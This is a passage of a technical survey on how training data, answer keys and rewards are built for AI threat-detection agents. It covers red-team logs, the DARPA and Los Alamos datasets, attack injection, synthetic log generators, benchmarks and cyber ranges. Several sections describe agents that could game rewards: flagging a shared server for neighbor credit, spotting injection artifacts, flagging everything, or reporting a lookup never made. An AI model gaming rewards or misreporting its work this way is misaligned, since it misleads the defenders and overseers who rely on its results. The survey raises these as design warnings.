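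| Red team | Whatever the operators decide to try | The operators' judgment |

Atomic Red Team is a free library of such tests. An atomic test of data theft at Calder would take a few seconds to produce the day 17 record of an archiving program, with no stolen login before it and no 40 GB upload after it. That is enough to check whether a rule fires, but a single test has none of the connections between days 3, 9, 10 and 17 that a threat hunter needs.

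Caldera, MITRE's free adversary emulation software, installs a small program on each test machine, sends it commands from a prepared attacker profile, and uses what earlier commands find in later ones. It also logs each command, so the operator doesn't have to record them by hand. It can only choose from actions that somebody has already programmed.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes emulation plans that lay out the steps of a real group's campaign in order. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE builds the campaigns for its product tests. Analysts work out a group's methods from public reports and samples of its malware. Developers then write their own tools and break into an imitation of a victim's network. Detection engineers examine the traces to establish what a defender should be able to see. Such a campaign can reproduce the order and purpose of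 the steps, but only as far as the public reports describe them.

### From the operator's log to labeled telemetry

Suppose Calder hires a red team in September to repeat the March intrusion. The operator's log has one line per action, for example "10:42:07, clerk's workstation, listed all user accounts." Calder's telemetry has hundreds of lines for that minute, and a labeler has to find the ones the action produced.

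The labeler first has to align the timestamps, because the operator's laptop and Calder's computers keep time separately, and some logs use local time while others use universal time. Before the exercise, the operator can run a harmless command containing a random string on every machine. If the laptop shows 10:00:00 and the endpoint log shows 09:59:13, the labeler subtracts 47 seconds from the operator's times for that machine. Repeating this after the exercise shows whether the clocks drifted. Many remote-control programs check for commands only at intervals, so a command may run up to a minute or so after the operator types it. The labeler therefore needs to match the text of the command as well as its time. File dates don't help if the red team has changed them, as CISA's team did in its 2023 test of a federal agency.

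The labeler then connects each command to the activity it caused. Endpoint logs record an identifier for every process (a running program) and for the process that started it. The labeler starts from the red team's remote-control program and follows the chain to the command window it opened, the programs that ran there and the files they touched. Computers reuse process identifiers, so the start time has to match too. Network logs usually don't identify the process behind a connection, so the labeler matches them to endpoint records by machine, port, destination and time.

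The chain breaks when an attacker gets the operating system to start a process for them, because the process then appears to come from the system. CISA's team did this with scheduled tasks and new services. It also loaded a remote-control program directly into memory. In these cases the labeler depends on the operator's notes, which sometimes aren't enough. The agency's Solaris servers recorded the name of each program but not its folder. The team had placed a malicious copy of a log-forwarding program, splunkd, one folder away from the real one, and both left the same record.

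The last step is to decide which of the connected records are malicious. The record of the red team's archiving program clearly is. But the new archive may trigger an antivirus scan, and the nightly backup may copy it. The attack caused both events, though neither is harmful. The file server that supplied the old script also served fifty colleagues that hour. A labeler could mark only what the operator did, everything the operator caused, or everything the operator touched.

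Records outside the red team's attack chain are normally labeled harmless, which assumes that no one else had broken in. CISA had reason to doubt this in 2023, when it found that an unknown third party had exploited the same vulnerability its team used to get in.

### How much of the DARPA recordings is malicious?

DARPA's Transparent Computing program produced the best-known case of this dispute. Its exercises staged attacks on computers and recorded the computers' activity in detail. Researchers mostly use the third and fifth exercises, E3 and E5, and turn each recording into a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and network connections. A link means that one node acted on another, such as a process reading a file. DARPA published written descriptions of the attacks but no explicit labels, as *ORCHID* (2024) points out, so each research group had to make its own.

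The strict approach labels only what the official descriptions identify. Two detectors, Orthrus and Velox, use it, as does *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on these logs. The broad approach also labels nodes within a few links of a known attack node. *ORCHID* takes a middle approach and labels every process on the path between an attack's starting point and its final effects.

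*threaTrace* (2021) also loosened the scoring. It counts an attack node as found if the detector flagged that node or any node within two links of it. A flagged harmless node counts as a false positive only if no attack node is within two links. The reasoning is that an analyst who investigates an alarm will follow the connections and find the attack.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, measured how these choices affect a score. They kept ThreaTrace's alarms on the E3 recording CADETS fixed and changed only the labels and the scoring rule. ThreaTrace had raised 994 alarms on 357,173 nodes.

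| Label set | Precision, counting only labeled alarms | Precision with credit for neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's, 12,852 attack nodes | 7 of 994 (0.7%) | 12,847 of 13,690 (93.8%) |
| Orthrus's, 46 attack nodes | 9 of 994 (0.9%) | 26 of 704 (3.7%) |

The denominator of the 93.8% combines 12,847 attack nodes, nearly all of which ThreaTrace never flagged, with the 843 alarms that had no attack node nearby, so the figure is not the share of alarms that were real. By ThreaTrace's own labels, an analyst who opened all 994 alarms would have found seven attack nodes.

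Another detector, MAGIC, has a precision of 94.4% with ThreaTrace's labels but below 0.1% with Orthrus's, on identical alarms. Much of this drop comes from the lower base rate of malicious nodes in Orthrus's labels. Flagging nodes at random would give a precision of 3.6% with ThreaTrace's labels and 0.013% with Orthrus's.

Moon and colleagues don't judge which labels are correct, and the strict ones have gaps too. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found attacks in DARPA's reports that were missing from the Orthrus labels and added 21 malicious nodes by hand. Strict labels also depend on how thorough the official description is. ThreaTrace's developers left one of the attackers' implants out of a diagram because DARPA's file had too little information about it.

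*PIDSMaker* (2026) tries to settle the matter in practice by running eight detectors on the same labels. That works only if the scoring is also the same. In the table, changing from ThreaTrace's labels to Orthrus's slightly raises precision under one rule and reduces it almost to zero under the other. Moon and colleagues also found that four of the nine detector implementations they inspected used the test labels to choose a model version or an alarm threshold. Removing this use of the test labels from four configurations built with *PIDSMaker* lowered their scores by 0.16 to 0.33 but didn't change the ranking of the detectors. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many attacks a detector finds at each level of precision.

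Crediting neighbors in a reward is dangerous. Nearly all of Calder's 1,000 computers connect to the shared file server, so doing this would mark almost the whole company as compromised when the intruder worked on four machines. An agent could flag the file server every month and get credit for any intrusion that came near it, without learning anything about intruders. A safer reward gives credit only for the steps the operator took and neither rewards nor penalizes alarms on their side effects, such as the antivirus scan.

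### The Los Alamos logins

The DARPA attacks took place in an exercise, but Los Alamos National Laboratory recorded its red team on a working network. Alexander Kent, a researcher there, released the data in 2015 as *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events*, which covers 58 days, 12,425 users and 17,684 computers.

| Kind of event | Events | Labeled as red team |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and related authentication | 1,051,430,459 | 749 |
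| Programs starting and stopping | 426,045,096 | 0 |
| Network connections | 129,977,412 | 0 |
| Lookups of internet names | 40,821,591 | 0 |

About one authentication event in 1.4 million is a labeled attack, which is far closer to a real base rate than the rate in most test data. Each label gives a time, an account, and the source and destination computers. The programs that the red team then ran have no labels, so detecting one would count as a false positive. Researchers treat the remaining authentication events, which are also unlabeled, as harmless. Outsiders can't check them for a real intruder because the laboratory replaced names with codes.

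### CTI-REALM: an answer key for detection rules

Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses staged attacks to test whether an agent can write a detection rule. The team started from 37 public reports on attacks and detection methods, chosen partly because it could recreate the attacks accurately. It ran the attacks on real Linux machines, on Microsoft's container service and in Microsoft's wider cloud. It adapted some of them from Atomic Red Team. Each of the 12 log sources covers one to three days and includes ordinary background activity.

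The agent receives a description of the behavior to detect and can search the reports and logs. It must submit a Sigma rule, which is a detection rule in a format that works across security products, and a search query that finds the attack. The answer key for each task lists the ATT&CK techniques, the log tables worth searching, and text patterns for particular fields. In the task on stealing clipboard contents, the program name must be wl-paste, xclip or xsel, and a command shell must have started the program. Each row the agent's query returns counts as a correct detection if it fits every pattern.

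This key therefore doesn't trace rows back to an operator's log. A programmer who used xclip to copy text from a command window would create a row that the key counts as an attack. The key works as a second detection rule, and the score measures how well the agent's query agrees with it. Chakraborty and colleagues combine precision and recall into one figure, F1, which is low if either is low, and compute it across the returned rows. Taken literally, this method can't penalize a query for the attack rows it misses.

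They present the scoring as a reward for reinforcement learning as well as a test:

| What earns reward | Weight | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant threat reports | 0.125 | A language model's grade |
| Identifying the techniques | 0.075 | Overlap with the key |
| Searching the right log tables | 0.10 | Overlap with the key |
| Running at least two successful queries | 0.05 | Yes or no |
| Quality of the final query and rule | 0.65 | F1 for the query, a language model's grade for the rule |

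An agent could earn up to 0.35 while submitting a useless rule. The fourth item rewards any two queries that run, whatever they look for, though at 0.05 the incentive is small.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested 16 model configurations on 50 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.637, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.624. The average score across models was 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on containers and 0.282 on the wider cloud, where every task was a multi-step attack. *CTI-REALM*, a later Microsoft blog post, adds an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reports scores between 0.624 and 0.685 for the top three models, all from Anthropic.

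When Chakraborty and colleagues took away the tools for finding threat reports, the scores of the top five models fell by 0.077 to 0.150. They conclude that worse detection rules caused the drop. Their own numbers suggest a duller explanation. Without those tools the first item in the table is automatically zero, which costs Claude Opus 4.5 about 0.11 of its 0.150. The loss in rule quality accounts for only about 0.04. (The split is approximate because it combines results from the 50 tasks with results from a subset of 25.)

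Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can't test rules against the data volumes of a real SOC or against long periods of normal activity. Its three days of logs leave out most monthly jobs, so false positives look rarer than they would be in use.

### MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE has used emulated campaigns to test commercial security products since 2018. Vendors volunteer, MITRE carries out the attack step by step, and its staff record what each product reported at every sub-step. According to Sophos, one of the vendors, the useful ratings are General, Tactic and Technique, and a product that raises no alert gets None.

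The latest published results came out in December 2025. In that round, MITRE (2025) emulated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking employees and exploiting cloud systems, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. For the first time, the attacks extended into cloud infrastructure and included reconnaissance, in which attackers gather information about a target.

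MITRE also tests for false positives. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that one of the seven tests of whether products could block an attack contained only harmless activity, and that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. After the 2024 round, William Booth, who ran the program, told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates, as MITRE reports on its own site. In 2025, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. Forrester attributes the low counts to vendors merging related alerts into cases, not to their products detecting less.

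MITRE dropped another of the seven tests entirely because it was too difficult to tell legitimate administrative work from malicious actions. In that test, an attacker changed the trust settings of a company's login system. Knowing who ran each command is evidently not enough to decide how a product should have responded.

The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's test fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round. Forrester thinks some vendors put their own product work first. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said his team makes the test harder each year to push the industry forward and sometimes gets the balance wrong. Trifiletti describes the changes in participation as natural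 variation.

IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* makes the more basic criticism that the evaluation is an open-book test. MITRE announces months ahead which attacker it will emulate, vendors tune their products for the scenario, and they may change settings during the run as long as MITRE marks the change. A detection that appears only after such a change shows that the vendor can catch an attack it knows about, which matters to a customer only if someone will do the same tuning on the customer's systems. Brook Chelmo of the vendor Exabeam calls the result "MITRE Mode," a configuration that nobody would run in practice.

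MITRE publishes no scores or rankings from its evaluations, and vendors calculate the figures behind claims of "100 percent detection" themselves. In the 2021 round, a single step could count as several detections, so a carelessly calculated percentage could exceed 100. MITRE has since changed its measures several times, so results from different years aren't comparable. Field Effect (2026), a participant in the 2026 evaluations, also warns in a press release disclaimer that results from a controlled test may not reflect performance in every real environment.

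The British testing company SE Labs runs a rival program, PIVOT, which has signed up Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. Its testers also imitate known attack groups, and analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes results in January 2027. Poireault reports that Clancy welcomed the additional testing.

### Costs, rules and warnings

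Realistic campaigns take a lot of time. CISA's 2023 test took about eight months, including three spent working with the tested agency's defenders afterwards, and it produced one set of labels for one organization.

Automated simulation is far cheaper. Picus Labs, part of a company that sells such simulations, ran 338 million of them on customers' live networks in the first half of 2026 (Help Net Security, *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense*, 2026). But block rates depended heavily on which version of an attack was simulated. Defenses blocked Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, 94% of the time when it took passwords from the memory area where Windows usually keeps them. They blocked it 17% of the time when it read other parts of memory, and 3% when it took passwords from the Windows registry. A developer who simulated only the first version would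 get many labeled examples of password theft, but they would teach a detector very little about the other two versions.

Emulation plans are also based on attacks that somebody caught and wrote about, so they contain only known techniques. Human operators can go somewhat beyond the reports by improvising. For example, CISA's team wrote its own version of a common tool for querying the network directory and avoided reusing file names that defenders might recognize.

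Authorized operators work under rules of engagement, agreed limits on what they may do, so their traces differ from an intruder's. CISA's team left the system logs intact so that the agency could reconstruct everything, whereas real intruders sometimes clear them. The team also told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server soon after breaking in. In the 2026 test of the water utility, the SOC cut off the phished workstations within 2 to 20 minutes. CISA's contacts there then ran the team's program on a chosen machine so that the test could continue. The later records still show real attack techniques, but a detector trained on the whole sequence would be learning from an intruder who regained access with the victim's help.

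Defenders who expect a test may watch more closely than usual or postpone maintenance, which makes the telemetry around the attack less typical. CISA avoided this in 2023 by giving the tested agency's defenders no notice. A SOC that knows about a test can also assume that anything odd comes from the red team, and so could miss a real intruder.

Advance knowledge of a test can even reverse the labels. Yang, Chen and colleagues classified alerts triggered by invited testers at the Illinois center as having a legitimate explanation, but an adversary emulation exercise would label the same activity as an attack. A developer who pooled the two sources without relabeling would train a detector on contradictory labels for the same behavior.

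## Injecting attacks into ordinary logs and generating logs

A red team's records label one attack on one network. In attack injection, a developer reuses those records by copying them, changing the times and names to fit another network, and merging them with that network's ordinary logs. In log generation, a program writes both the attack and the background logs from a description of a company and a scenario. Both methods make labeling easy because the developer knows which records belong to the attack. But a detector may learn to recognize those records by something unrelated to the attack.

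### One recording in Calder's logs

Suppose Calder wants examples of an intruder keeping access to a machine by creating a scheduled task, a Windows feature that starts a program at a set time. OTRF Security-Datasets, a public collection of recorded attacks, contains one. According to a copy reposted by the user gammmaaa, it comes from a machine called WORKSTATION5 in the network domain THESHIRE, in September 2020. The task is named "MordorSchtask."

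The developer chooses a buyer's laptop and a Tuesday in May at 14:20, then shifts every record's timestamp by the same amount so that the attack starts at that time. A program replaces WORKSTATION5 with the laptop's name, THESHIRE with Calder's domain, and the recorded account with the buyer's. The developer then has to decide which records to label as malicious. The recording begins with two Windows update programs closing, which the attack didn't cause, so labeling the whole recording as malicious would teach a detector that Windows updates are attacks. The program then merges the recording with the ordinary logs and sorts all the records by time.

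The result can give itself away in many places:

| Where the join shows | What gives the injected attack away |
|---|---|
| Names | "MordorSchtask" or the old machine name survives inside a command or file path |
| Account numbers | Windows also identifies accounts by number, and the buyer's name appears with a stranger's number |
| Times | A second time field still reads 2020, or the steps follow each other at a tester's pace |
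| Process identifiers | Another program on the laptop already has the same number, or the parent process never started |
| Login sessions | The records refer to a session that never begins in Calder's log |
| Record numbers | Windows numbers each computer's records in order, and the inserted ones break the sequence |
| Other logs | The laptop connects to a server, but no name lookup, login ticket or network connection appears elsewhere |
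| Software | A file path names a version of Windows that Calder doesn't run |
| Logging settings | The records contain fields that Calder doesn't collect |
| Repetition | The same recording, used 50 times, leaves the same sequence 50 times |
| The user | The buyer's laptop was closed for a meeting at 14:20 |
| Consequences | The attacker deletes a file, and the buyer opens it ten minutes later |

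A carefully written program can fix most of these problems. The last two are harder because the background logs come from a day when the attack did not happen.

A mismatch between an injected attack and the logs around it matters only if the detector uses the data that reveals it. Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*, give the example of network traffic with realistic content but unrealistic timing, which is a valid test only for a detector that ignores timing. An agent that writes its own database queries can use every field. If injection left record numbers out of sequence, the agent could search for them, find every injected attack in training with no false alarms, and earn full reward, yet find no real intruders once deployed.

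### Shortcuts in mixed data

A shortcut is a pattern that separates the classes in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Arp and colleagues found shortcuts in a fifth of the 30 papers they reviewed. In an experiment that closely resembles injection, they combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores and trained two existing detectors on the mixture. They then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play.

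| Detector | Measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| DREBIN | Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS | Accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| OPSEQS | Recall | 88.3% | 73.4% |

One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was a link to Google Play. The detector had partly learned which store an app came from. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

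Arp and colleagues' best-known case in intrusion detection is Kitsune, which uses a group of small neural networks. Each learns to reproduce measurements of normal traffic, and a poor reproduction signals an anomaly. Kitsune's test data included traffic recorded on a network of internet-connected devices that became infected with Mirai, malware that recruits such devices for attacks. Arp and colleagues plotted this traffic over time and found that the infection stood out because the number of packets jumped. The benign activity also stopped when the infection began, although on a real network the other devices would carry on.

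They then built a much simpler detector that counts packets in ten-second windows, learns the normal range from the clean start of the recording, and flags any window outside that range. It performed about as well as Kitsune overall and better at low false positive rates. Since a packet counter can pass this test, Kitsune's result is no evidence that its neural networks learned anything subtler, though it also doesn't prove that they relied on packet volume.

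Developers can run the same check on injected data. If a simple model that sees only record numbers, time gaps and field formats finds the attacks, the joins reveal them. To fix this, developers can also inject harmless recordings, such as one of an administrator creating a scheduled task on the same test network, and shift and rename them in the same way as the attacks. The joins then appear in both classes and no longer predict the label, much as drawing both classes from Google Play removed the store as a clue.

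### Real attacks in the ordinary background

The background can also contain attacks that nobody has labeled. Suppose Calder's developer injects 12 recorded attacks into the March logs before anyone knows about the stolen contracts. The training set labels those 12 as malicious and everything else as harmless, including the day 17 upload. A perfect detector would raise 13 alarms, but only 12 would count as correct, so its measured precision would be 92%.

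The score barely drops, but what the detector learns can be worse than the score suggests. The 12 injected attacks may contain joins, while the real one has none and is labeled "harmless." Both facts teach the detector to look for joins. The real intruder also used stolen passwords and ordinary tools, the behavior Calder most needs a detector to notice.

The developer could catch the upload by investigating apparent false positives before penalizing the agent for them. Using older logs also helps because there has been more time to correct their labels, though even background logs from three months earlier could contain the activity of an undiscovered spy.

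### Building the background as well

A developer can avoid unknown intruders in the logs by generating the ordinary activity too. Uetz and colleagues built SOCBED, a simulated company network that runs on one ordinary PC and includes servers, employees' computers, scripted users and an attacker who carries out multistep attacks. The attack actually takes place on the simulated machines, so the name lookups, logins and process identifiers are consistent with each other. Scripts control when each step happens, but matching a step to its log records still takes the kind of work described for red teams.

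SOCBED makes experiments easy to repeat. Its random choices use a fixed seed, so other researchers can reproduce them, and automatic tests check that the components work after installation. A researcher can change one setting, such as what Windows logs, and run the same attack again, which is impossible on a working network because the network keeps changing. Uetz and colleagues tested repeatability with an experiment on detecting a multistep intrusion, and concluded that others could reproduce it on ordinary PCs. This is good evidence of repeatability, but it doesn't show that the scripted users behave like a company's staff.

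Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) generate longer attacks from recorded pieces in *SAGA*. They ran 169 Caldera actions, recorded the activity of a Windows computer, and matched the records to Caldera's log of its commands. For each action, they wrote rules to separate the attack's events from background activity. An accurate label can still describe a poor imitation of an attack. For example, one action labeled as phishing only downloads a spreadsheet from GitHub, with no email or victim.

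SAGA then turns each action into a template, replacing specific names with general ones. Firefox becomes "browser," and a particular malicious archive becomes "phishing file." The template also lists what the step needs and what it produces, so a step that opens a phishing file can only follow one that delivers it. To generate a campaign, SAGA selects templates stage by stage, fills in names from real malware reports or a random generator, and leaves a gap after each step. It merges the result with recordings of ordinary activities such as watching videos, compiling code and playing games. SAGA labels each malicious event with its attack stage, technique and action.

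The ratio of attack events to background events can be realistic. In the day-long logs, one campaign modeled on the criminal group FIN7 has 22 malicious events among 14.6 million, about one in 665,000. Another, modeled on the Russian espionage group APT28, has 14,137, or about one in 1,000.

SAGA treats activity from different templates as belonging to unrelated processes. In a real attack, the intruder's remote-control program often starts several of the steps, and defenders connect those steps by following the chain of processes. A detector trained on SAGA would have far fewer of these chains to learn from.

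Huang and colleagues checked SAGA mainly by running existing detectors on its logs. Unicorn, which classifies a whole recording at once, generally did well. AirTag, which classifies single events, raised 301,069 false alarms on the 15-minute APT28 log and missed 14,098 malicious events. These results show that the detectors can process the logs, but detection scores, high or low, don't establish that the logs resemble real ones.

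To train models to recognize techniques, SAGA made 100 variants of each of the 169 templates and divided the 16,900 examples among training, validation and test sets. If the variants of one template fall in more than one set, the test attacks are renamed copies of the training attacks. A model trained on SAGA's logs also recognized techniques in a separate dataset it hadn't seen, which is a more relevant result.

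Other generators focus on making records consistent with each other. Cisco Talos' *Introducing EvidenceForge* attributes most unconvincing logs to tools that write each format separately, so that a process in one log has no counterpart in another. EvidenceForge creates each event once and writes it to more than 20 kinds of log with the same time, process identifier and login session. It adds the name lookup before a connection to a named server and the exchange of login tickets before a network login. Network logs include a connection only if a sensor at its location in the scenario would have seen the traffic.

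In EvidenceForge, a language model helps write the scenario, but an ordinary program generates the logs. Each attack comes with one document describing the company and another giving the ground truth. The software checks scenarios for missing or contradictory references, which tests their consistency but not their realism. Cisco Talos acknowledges that no purely synthetic dataset will fool an experienced analyst every time.

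*LEGION* (2026), a test for language-model agents, simulates harmless anomalies more thoroughly. Its simulated company produces ten streams of workplace events and three of cloud events. When an employee travels, for example, the login comes from an unfamiliar country and an unknown device, as it might if someone had stolen the password. The agent has to consider the employee's circumstances to tell travel from theft. This simulation is closer to the problem at Calder than a background of routine activity, but it covers only the harmless explanations that the designers thought of.

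### The Cyber Defense Benchmark

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) uses recorded attacks to test open threat hunting. It draws on 106 procedures from the OTRF collection, covering 86 ATT&CK sub-techniques. For each hunt, a campaign simulator shifts the recordings' times and disguises their names to produce a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The same settings always produce the same database. According to The Indian Express, between 1% and 5% of the records are malicious, compared with 0.01% of alerts at the Illinois center.

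The agent receives a short threat briefing but no questions about particular events. It searches the logs with SQL and submits the exact timestamps of the events it considers malicious, which a program compares with the answer key. To pass, a model must find at least half of the malicious events in every ATT&CK tactic, a threshold that Chona and colleagues call the minimum for a SOC to use it unsupervised.

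The first reported results cover five models in 26 campaigns that included all but one of the procedures. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average. It reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached 50% on none. No model found every malicious event in any run.

A larger comparison covered 11 models. The figures below come from *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, an article by the organizers of the security conference Black Hat MEA.

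| Model | Malicious events flagged | Coverage score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | 0.46 | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.24% | 0.17 | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | not reported | $0.19 |

Press reports have confused the coverage score, which concerns stages of the attack, with the share of events flagged. The coverage score is about ten times higher. Ambuj Kumar, one of the benchmark's three creators, told The Indian Express that the best model found 44 or 45 things out of 100, but the same article reports that it detected 4 to 5% of malicious events. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports a 46% success rate. Kumar's figure and the 46% both seem to describe coverage.

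The low share of events flagged probably reflects the test's interface as well as the models' skill. Claude Opus 4.6 saw 159 malicious events per run on average and reported 113. If 113 is about 4.5% of the total, a typical run has around 2,500 malicious events. The agent can make up to 50 queries and sees ten records at a time. If the ten-record limit applies to each query, the agent can view at most 500 records, so even perfect searches would show it only a fifth of the malicious ones. A query that packs many timestamps into one row could get around this limit.

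The model would have raised its score to only about 6% by flagging everything it saw, so it lost most of its points because it never retrieved the relevant events. Some models also treated the task as finished and stopped before using up their queries.

The measure is strange for a hunt. Calder's analyst succeeded by finding one login and tracing the intrusion from it. If she had named the four computers and the stolen accounts but listed only 50 of 2,500 malicious records, she would have scored 2%. Counting events also gives the most weight to whichever attack technique produces the most records.

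The published scores stop at Claude Opus 4.7, which did worse than Opus 4.6, so 3.8% is a result for models available in spring 2026. Newer models have done well on other defensive tests. Kassianik and colleagues found that the strongest came close to their best Boss of the SOC score within about 20 tool calls, but that contest asks specific questions. Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation* describes planting an intrusion in a running copy of the company's own product and grading each tool call as well as the answer, because a model can otherwise call a malicious file clean by describing a lookup it never made. These tests don't show how a newer model would do on an open hunt through 100,000 records.

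The benchmark's creators also have a commercial interest in its result. They work for Simbian, which Kumar founded and runs and which sells AI agents for SOCs. It released an agent for threat hunting in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Simbian adds AI threat hunting agent to expand autonomous SecOps platform* (2026). Simbian says the models failed because they need surrounding software to supply context and keep them investigating, which is what the company sells. That may be right, but Simbian supports it in a press release with a claim of 95% accuracy in production, which isn't comparable with the benchmark's scores. An agent that flagged nothing would be 95% to 99% accurate on the benchmark's data.

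### An answer key made from existing rules

Chona and colleagues derive the answer key from Sigma rules, public detection rules of the kind CTI-REALM asks agents to write. If a recorded password theft leaves 300 records and the rules match 40, only those 40 count as correct answers. An agent gets no credit for finding the other 260, and any attack step that no rule matches is left out of the test.

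A program that ran the same free rules would therefore score 100%, far more than Claude Opus 4.6 did. This makes the models' failure look worse, but a success would also show less, because a model could pass by remembering public rules and turning them into queries, and still be unable to hunt for anything the rules miss.

The Indian Express reports that all the models missed some techniques because those techniques leave very faint traces. But every event in the answer key matched a written rule, so "faint" must mean that the traces are few among 100,000 records.

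The key is still useful for testing whether an agent can search a large log for known signs of attack. The recordings show real attack procedures, so a rule that matches one has probably found something malicious, though in other settings rules also match harmless activity and produce noisy labels. Using the key as a reward would be riskier. Chona and colleagues built the benchmark as a reinforcement-learning environment, but training on it would push an agent toward imitating rules that a company can already run for almost nothing. The reward would also need a penalty for wrong flags, or the best strategy would be to submit every timestamp in the database.

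A better answer key would be a record of the commands run by the people who made the recordings, with each command linked to the events it caused. Because they ran each procedure on purpose, the key could be used to credit steps that no rule covers.

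## Cyber ranges and self-play between attacking and defending agents

Logs, whether real or synthetic, don't change in response to a defender's actions. An agent that studies Calder's March logs can identify the clerk's workstation, but it can't disconnect the machine and see what the intruder does next. It can do this in a cyber range, an isolated or simulated network for practicing attack and defense. The range's software also tracks which machines the attacker controls, so a program can score the defender immediately.

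### What the defender sees and does

Some ranges are simulators, which represent a network as variables in one program. They run fast enough for an agent to practice for millions of steps. Other ranges use real operating systems, usually on virtual machines, where the attacker runs real commands and leaves real files and logs.

CybORG is the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions for defending agents. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) describes the second challenge, CAGE 2. The attacker starts on an employee's computer and has to work through the company's servers to disrupt a critical service on an operational server. The defender can remove malicious programs, restore a machine to a known safe state, or place decoys, which are fake services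 that no legitimate user needs.

| Environment | What the defender sees | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan, a simulator | How machines connect, and which are vulnerable or compromised | Scan the network, restore a machine, place a decoy |
| CAGE 2, a simulator | Four bits of information on each of 13 machines | Six kinds of action, or 145 choices once the targets are counted |
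| Cyberwheel, a simulator | Whether an alert has fired for each machine, now or earlier | Place a decoy, remove one, do nothing |
| SecRespond, real operating systems | A copy of a compromised machine's disk, with alerts and scan results | Search the copy from a command line and write reports |

The first three rows describe versions of the simulators that recent studies used, though other setups are possible. These versions leave out the hardest part of Calder's problem. The Yawning Titan defender sees directly which machines are compromised, while Calder didn't learn this until day 61. In CAGE 2, routine monitoring has a 95% chance of detecting an ordinary break-in. An agent trained in either simulator mostly learns how to respond to an intrusion rather than how to recognize one.

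Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, call such information "magic" observations because no real monitoring tool could supply it. Their paper collects advice from 25 specialists at a November 2025 workshop, so it is expert opinion, not experimental evidence. They recommend basing the agent's observations on alerts and logs from real tools, and adding simulated employees whose harmless but unusual behaviour makes the defender's job harder. They also recommend checking a simulator against real software, since an agent may otherwise learn the simulator's quirks.

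Hicks and colleagues divide the differences between a cyber range and reality into two gaps. The virtualization gap concerns the network, its users and its attackers. The modeling gap concerns how the designer turns these into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A range could run real Windows machines and still have a large modeling gap if the agent saw only one bit of information about each machine.

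### Putting a price on a compromised machine

A typical reward in the examples from Hicks and colleagues is −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for doing nothing. Many designers also want to penalize disruption to users. Leaving out the small bonus for inaction, the reward at each step is then

−L × (compromised machines) − C × (defensive actions) − U × (users who can't work)

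Suppose an intruder controls the Calder clerk's workstation at the start of a 100-step exercise. After each restore by the defender, the workstation stays clean for four steps and the intruder retakes it in the fifth. Each restore interrupts the clerk for one step. Disconnecting the workstation after the first step ends the intrusion, but the clerk can't work for the remaining 99 steps. The table gives the total penalty for each policy, with the lowest in bold.

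| L | C | U | Ignore the intruder | Restore every time | Disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 200 | 60 | **3** |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 200 | **80** | 102 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | **10** | 42 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 240 | **110** |

Changing only the penalty for disruption trains the defending agent toward a different policy, even though the intruder behaves the same way. With no penalty, the highest-scoring defender simply disconnects a clerk's computer.

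In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025), a simulated defender earns 100 points for stopping an attack. It loses 8 for limiting traffic from one address, 8 for blocking a legitimate request, and 40 for closing a port (a numbered channel through which a computer offers services). A defender that stops one attack can therefore limit one address, block eleven legitimate requests and still gain 4 points. Whether a business would accept that result depends on who sent the eleven requests.

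Designers also disagree about whether to reward or penalize the same action. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) started from a Cyberwheel reward based on expert advice, which deducted 20 points for placing a decoy. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a more proactive defender. One of the resulting rewards gave 20 points for placing a decoy and deducted 5 for doing nothing. An agent trained on it earns points for placing decoys even if no attacker comes near them.

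### Sparse and shaped rewards

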